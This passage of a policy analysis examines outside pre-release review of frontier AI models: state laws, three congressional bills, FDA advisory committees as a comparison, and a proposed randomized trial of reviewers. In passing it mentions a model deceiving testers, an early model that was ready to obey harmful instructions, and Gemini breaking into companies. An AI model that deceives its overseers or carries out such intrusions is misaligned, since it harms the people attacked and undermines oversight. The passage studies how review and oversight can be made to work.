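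American states have mostly chosen to require disclosure. Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributed this to the controversy over SB 1047, an earlier California bill, which led state lawmakers to focus more on transparency and less on liability. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report on each new frontier model, including the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, and Illinois also has a frontier safety law.

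The California and New York laws also count some deception by a model as a safety incident, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out. California excludes deception that occurs in a test designed to bring it out, so a developer would not have to report a result like Apollo's on Claude Opus 4 as an incident. Neither state requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model.

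The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary pledge. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX's AI division and Nvidia signed it on 29 September, and the president called the approach corporate "self-policing". According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the one-page accord commits the companies to internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, audits and outside evaluation.

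At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. They also aim to have an independent committee of each company's board review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditor will monitor model safety, but nothing announced so far gives it the power to delay a release. Four weeks is also very little time to choose an auditor and negotiate access, given how long OpenAI and its four assessors took to agree on terms.

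### Three bills in Congress

Three federal proposals would create a legal power to block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared them on 4 December in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system of evaluations, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | Who reviews the model? | Who can stop it? | Status on 4 December 2026 |
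|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | The government, if it finds the model dangerous; no binding federal safety standards | Rep. Lori Trahan's revision of a July bill; the original Republican co-sponsor has not formally joined |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The government, whose approval a developer needs before releasing an advanced model | New bill from Sen. Adam Schiff |
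| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies, before internal or external deployment | The Commerce Secretary, if the model seems unacceptably dangerous | Discussion draft with two Democratic backers and one Republican |

The bills differ most in what happens when the evidence is incomplete. Under MONITOR, a model stays unreleased until the government approves it, so the developer has a strong reason to give reviewers what they need. The July version of FRONTIER let a company's work continue by default, and the Commerce Secretary could suspend it only if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

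Under a rule like MONITOR's, OpenAI might have had to delay GPT-5.5 until the UK institute could test the final safeguards. Under the July version of FRONTIER, the launch would probably have gone ahead, because an unfinished test doesn't prove that a catastrophe is imminent.

SAFE is the only one of the three that would put the government's own evaluators inside companies. They would test models before employees used them and again before public release, which covers a period that release reviews usually miss. The bill would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but the bill's main weakness is that most of its other measures would start only after 18 months.

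FRONTIER and MONITOR depend on private reviewers, so the rules on who picks and pays them would matter a great deal. If an unfavorable review could block a product, an AI developer would have as much reason to want a lenient one as the polluting plants in Gujarat did. A law that gave reviews this power but let developers choose their own reviewers might make reviews less honest than today's voluntary ones.

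None of the three is law. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They take over in January, and any bill not passed by then must start again. A bill would also need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. In September, Trump dismissed AI leaders' calls for regulation and called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax".

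### The case for a power to block, and its dangers

The public can lose much more from an unsafe release than the developer can, so a release may make sense for the developer even when the public would want the model held back. A government can decide on the public's behalf. It can also apply one standard to every developer, so that a careful company doesn't lose customers to a rival that skips the tests.

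Both companies involved in the June events support some form of government check on releases. In its statement objecting to the order, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. OpenAI has called for mandatory testing by CAISI. The Decoder suspected a commercial motive as well as real concern, because compulsory reviews favour large, well-funded companies and could shut cheaper Chinese models out of the US market.

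The most serious worry about the current system is that its decisions could be politically motivated. Anthropic was already in court with the Defense Department, which had labelled it a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The Center for American Progress warned that an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a model, or hold back a company's release to help a competitor. Both of these scenarios are hypothetical, but under secret rules it would be hard to show that they had not happened.

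The evidence on whether officials acted out of hostility to Anthropic in June is mixed. They let Fable 5 launch without objecting and restored it within weeks, which suggests they weren't trying to crush the company. They also restricted OpenAI, whose new model performed about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview on one hacking benchmark, so the two decisions fit the standard that the official described to Axios. But OpenAI got a request before its launch, while Anthropic got an order afterwards. That difference may reflect hostility, or only the timing of Amazon's call.

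Delay has drawbacks even when the government acts in good faith. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) argued that the restrictions could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals. Security staff also lose a tool for finding flaws in their own systems. A delay of 12 or 19 days is worthwhile if the release would otherwise have led to a serious attack, but it is hard to justify for every new model if the review rarely finds anything.

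OpenAI's proposal would have CAISI test models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected that such a requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with every frontier release. It also suggested that, with only about five frontier developers, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. But if an agency with a veto is slow or understaffed, it must either hold models back because it hasn't had time to test them or approve them without knowing much about them.

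The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes a division of labour that would help with several of these problems. CAISI would review models, and the export-control bureau could restrict one only on the basis of a written CAISI finding. The criteria would be public even if some technical details stayed classified. In an emergency, the government would have to send congressional committees written evidence of broad, ongoing harm within 48 hours. The emergency order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

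The expiry date would not have changed anything for Fable 5, which was back after 19 days. The written finding might have changed the outcome, because officials would have had to explain why a technique that worked on much weaker models justified a shutdown. But requiring proof of ongoing harm seems too strict, because the point of blocking a dangerous model is to act before harm occurs. A demonstrated, serious and likely danger would be a better standard.

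The power to block a release can also make companies less open with the people who test their models. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if that information can lead to a restriction, and recommends that the thresholds for review not depend on what companies volunteer. Outside researchers may also hesitate to report a minor flaw if the report could lead to a nationwide shutdown, while a competitor might be tempted to exaggerate a flaw.

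Publishing the evidence after each decision would discourage both kinds of abuse and help outsiders judge the decisions. The government has released neither its evidence against Fable 5 nor the results of any tests it ran on GPT-5.6, so outsiders can't properly check whether either delay prevented an attack.

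## How could we know whether outside review makes releases safer?

To measure the effect of an outside review, we would have to compare the release that followed it with the one the developer would have made without it, which we can't observe. Even if the US government published all its evidence on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, for example, nobody could see what would have happened without the two delays.

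### Why a list of cases isn't enough

Comparing reviewed models with unreviewed ones could mislead, because developers choose which models outsiders test. If they send out their most capable models, those models may cause more incidents than the others even if the reviews helped. Reviewed models may also look safer because careful companies commission more reviews, even if the reviewers contributed nothing.

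Developers also influence which reviews the public hears about. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, OpenAI said it has the final say over what goes into its system cards. Outsiders also need its approval to publish results from pre-release testing. Reviews that changed nothing, or that embarrassed the company, may therefore be missing from the public record.

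A developer that expects the UK institute to attack its safeguards may strengthen them first. The institute would then find few faults, and its review would look unnecessary even though it had prompted the improvements. A review can just as easily get too much credit, because a company's own staff often find the same faults, as Anthropic's did when Apollo tested Claude Opus 4.

### Anthropic's pause

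Developers also hold models back for their own reasons. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had paused general releases of new frontier models, a decision he linked to "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* explained that Anthropic first wanted its systems for detecting and preventing misuse to reach a higher standard. The company separately postponed training its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that no specific incident had prompted that delay.

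Amodei called for mandatory outside testing in the same essay, but news coverage of the pause does not attribute it to an outside reviewer's finding. If a red team had broken Anthropic's misuse safeguards in mid-November and advised the company to wait, the pause would have looked like one of the best examples of a reviewer changing a release, even though Anthropic might have paused anyway.

Outsiders may still have contributed indirectly to the pause. Amazon's attack on Fable 5 led to a costly shutdown in June, which gave Anthropic a reason to care about misuse safeguards, and METR's staff had recently been working inside the company. Nobody has publicly connected either of these to the pause. It would help to know how often developers delay a model without outside advice, but they rarely have to disclose a delay if they never published a launch date.

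### What researchers have counted

Outside testing before release has become more common. An early count, *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, found only one recent case in the public record, in which Google DeepMind gave the UK institute limited access to its models. By November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* found that five of eight companies reported some such testing.

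Three other studies measured what developers disclose. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covered agents, AI products that carry out tasks for users. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checked developers' reports against a published reporting standard. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) examined what companies reveal about models' written reasoning, including whether outsiders could study it.

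| Study | Sample | How the researchers scored it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Leading models from 8 companies | Company documents and survey answers | 5 companies reported outside testing, and 3 of those named a tester |
| *The 2025 AI Agent Index* | 30 agents | 45 pieces of information about each agent | Outside testing documented for 3 agents, no information for 23 |
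| Reed and colleagues | 3 reports from spring 2025 | For most tests, two analysts scored separately, then all three authors settled disagreements | No report gave concrete conditions that would disprove its conclusions |
| *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* | Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Two authors rated disclosure as full, partial or absent, and consulted outside researchers | Partial disclosure on third-party access at all three |

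These figures need careful interpretation. Most of the 30 agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so an agent with no documented testing may use a model that outsiders did test. Reed and colleagues chose reports already among the most detailed, and they excluded red teaming. Survey answers can also be ambiguous. In an earlier round, the Chinese company Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) answered "yes" when asked whether it had commissioned outside tests, but explained that it "intend[ed]" to share its model with organisations it preferred not to name.

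The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Its notes name the UK institute as a tester of Claude Opus 4.7, and four outside testers of GPT-5.5, including Apollo and CAISI. They mention only unnamed third parties for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI scored highest in risk assessment, partly because it worked with a diverse set of outside testers. A company could therefore improve its grade by inviting more testers, whatever it did with their findings.

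None of these studies counted how often an outside finding changed a model, its safeguards or its release date. We most want this figure, but system cards are a poor source for it. Brundage and colleagues note that the cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, with little detail about their methods. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that third-party testing is now normal at the major developers but doubts that the tests have any "teeth".

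### Drug advisory committees

Researchers have much better records of outside advice on new medicines. Before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether to approve a drug, it can convene an advisory committee, made up mostly of independent medical and scientific experts. The members usually vote, but the FDA doesn't have to follow their advice. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, compared the votes at 409 meetings from 2010 to 2021 with what the FDA did afterwards. They treated the majority view as the committee's advice. When a committee voted on several questions about a drug, they counted the advice as favourable if a majority supported approval for any use.

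| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA's decision after one year | FDA's decision by 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | Approved 127 of 149 (85%) | Approved 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Unfavourable | Had not approved 58 of 66 (88%) | Had not approved 40 of 60 (67%) |

The last column leaves out eight votes that a later vote replaced. When Daval and colleagues also counted votes on new uses, safety measures and withdrawals, the FDA's actions matched 262 of 298 votes, or 88%.

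The FDA seems much less likely to follow unfavourable votes in the last column, but new evidence often arrived after those votes. Among drugs it eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one. An AI developer can likewise reject a checkpoint and release a repaired version weeks later, so any count of how often developers follow advice needs a rule for when a model has changed enough to be a new case.

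High agreement doesn't prove that the committees influenced the FDA. Suppose the committee and the FDA never communicate, but each independently reaches the correct decision 94% of the time. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.94² + 0.06² = 0.887

Even without any influence, they would agree in about 89% of cases, slightly more than Daval and colleagues found. Influence matters only where the FDA would otherwise have decided differently, and the voting records don't identify those cases.

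Daval and colleagues also suggest that the FDA may organise committees in ways that favour the decision it already wants. The FDA held 50 meetings in 2012 but only 18 in 2021, and agreement could stay high if it stopped consulting committees when it expected to disagree with them. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* interprets the pattern this way, arguing that the FDA avoids reconvening advisers before controversial reversals to protect its reputation. The data show that the FDA rarely reconvened them but don't establish its reasons.

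The FDA comparison is useful mainly as a warning about how to interpret agreement between reviewers and decision-makers, since the two systems otherwise differ greatly. The FDA judges other companies' products, while an AI developer judges its own and earns money by releasing them. A drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it. The law requires most FDA advisory committee meetings to be public, whereas AI reviewers often work in private and may give no verdict on release, as in METR's review of gpt-oss.

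### A trial that developers could run

The FDA's records would be more informative if its officials had written down, before each vote, what they planned to do. AI developers could write down their release plans before each outside review. They could also assign reviewers at random, as researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat.

A trial would have to separate the effect of a reviewer's instructions from the reviewer's own habits. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied 2,611 job interviews that an AI agent conducted and human reviewers scored against a checklist. Two reviewers' scores for the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, while the agent improved by an estimated 0.53 over the study. When the stricter reviewer joined, the raw scores levelled off although the agent was getting better. Zhang and Esposito also could not tell whether the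 evaluations caused the improvement, because the company had no comparable unevaluated agent.

Leaving some frontier models unreviewed would give the clearest comparison, but it would be hard to justify for models that might be dangerous. A more acceptable trial would give every model two reviews and vary the instructions:

1. Before the reviews, the developer's decision makers record their release plan, how likely they think a serious problem is, and what evidence would change the plan.
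2. Two qualified teams test the same checkpoint for the same number of days. A random draw decides which team looks for reasons against release and which reports neutrally. The draw is repeated for each model, so both teams eventually play both roles.
3. Each team gives its verdict to an independent record keeper before the release decision, including the probability of specific problems if the developer released that checkpoint unchanged.
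4. The decision makers read the two reports in random order and update their plan after each one. Urgent dangers go to the developer immediately.
5. The developer logs each finding, whether its staff already knew about it, whether they could reproduce it, what they changed and why.
6. Six months after release, assessors who don't know which team had which instructions compare the verdicts with any incidents.

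Comparing releases where the critical report came first with those where the neutral report came first would show which kind changes more plans. The log would show how many findings were new to the company. To test whether developers prepare for reviews, the organisers could announce the subjects of some reviews months ahead and those of others only at the start. If reviewers found fewer faults after early announcements, the developers had probably fixed some in advance.

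Parts of this already exist. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that developers state which decision a safety claim supports and what evidence would overturn it. OpenAI kept a partial log when it explained its responses to the gpt-oss reviewers. California's SB 53 also requires large developers to write confidential quarterly reports on catastrophic risk from internal AI use, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026). These developers therefore already collect some of the necessary information.

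Probabilities would be better than a yes-or-no verdict because they show how confident each reviewer is. *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members* searched meeting transcripts from 2008 to 2022 for cancer-drug advisers who struggled to choose between yes and no. A vote count would not distinguish these advisers from confident ones who voted the same way.

### What a trial could detect

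The main obstacle is the small number of releases. *Evaluation reports* lists six reports that METR produced with developers in 2025. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* adds two for 2026, on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Even if several developers joined the trial, 20 releases a year would be an optimistic total.

The number of cases needed in each group is roughly

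n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates being compared. The factor 7.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. The rates in the table are assumptions, and the last two rows use the warning rates of the neutral and adversarial reviewers in the earlier decision model.

| Outcome | Rates compared | Cases needed per group | Time needed |
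|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incident after release | 5% and 10% | About 430 releases | 43 years |
| Developer changes its plan after the first report | 30% and 70% | 21 releases | About 2 years |
| Reviewer warns about a safe model | 20% and 50% | 36 reviews | Doesn't depend on releases |
| Reviewer warns about an unsafe model | 80% and 95% | 73 reviews | Doesn't depend on releases |

So a trial could fairly soon detect a large effect on developers' decisions, but not a halving of serious incidents. Measuring incidents (the first row) would also require a different design in which each release gets only one kind of review, because if the developer has read both reports, we can't tell which team's review affected the number of incidents.

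A year might be enough to compare what the teams find. For example, the critical team might find more confirmed problems in 15 of 20 models. If the instructions made no difference, there would be only about a 4% chance of a split at least that uneven.

Incident counts are a poor measure even with many releases, because they depend on who looks for incidents. Google disclosed in September 2026 that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal inquired, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A company with good monitoring and inquisitive reviewers may record more incidents than a careless one. If a warning stops a release, the model causes no public incidents, so nobody learns whether the warning was a false alarm. Models and safeguards also change after release, and unless the log records those changes,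 an incident in month five might count against a verdict on an earlier version of the system.

Testing reviewers on planted faults would avoid much of this. A developer could train copies of a model with known defects, such as the readiness to obey harmful instructions that an early version of Claude Opus 4 acquired by accident, and mix them with copies without those defects. Reviewers would not know which were which, so the organisers could count both misses and false alarms. The last two rows of the table add up to 109 reviews for each set of instructions. Completing both sets would take a team about 650 days if each review took three days.

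Results from tests with planted faults might not fully apply to real releases. Planted faults may be easier to find than ones that emerge during training, and a supposedly sound copy may have faults that nobody knows about. The developer would also lose nothing by believing a warning about a test copy, so these tests could measure how well reviewers detect faults, but not whether a company would delay a valuable product because of them.
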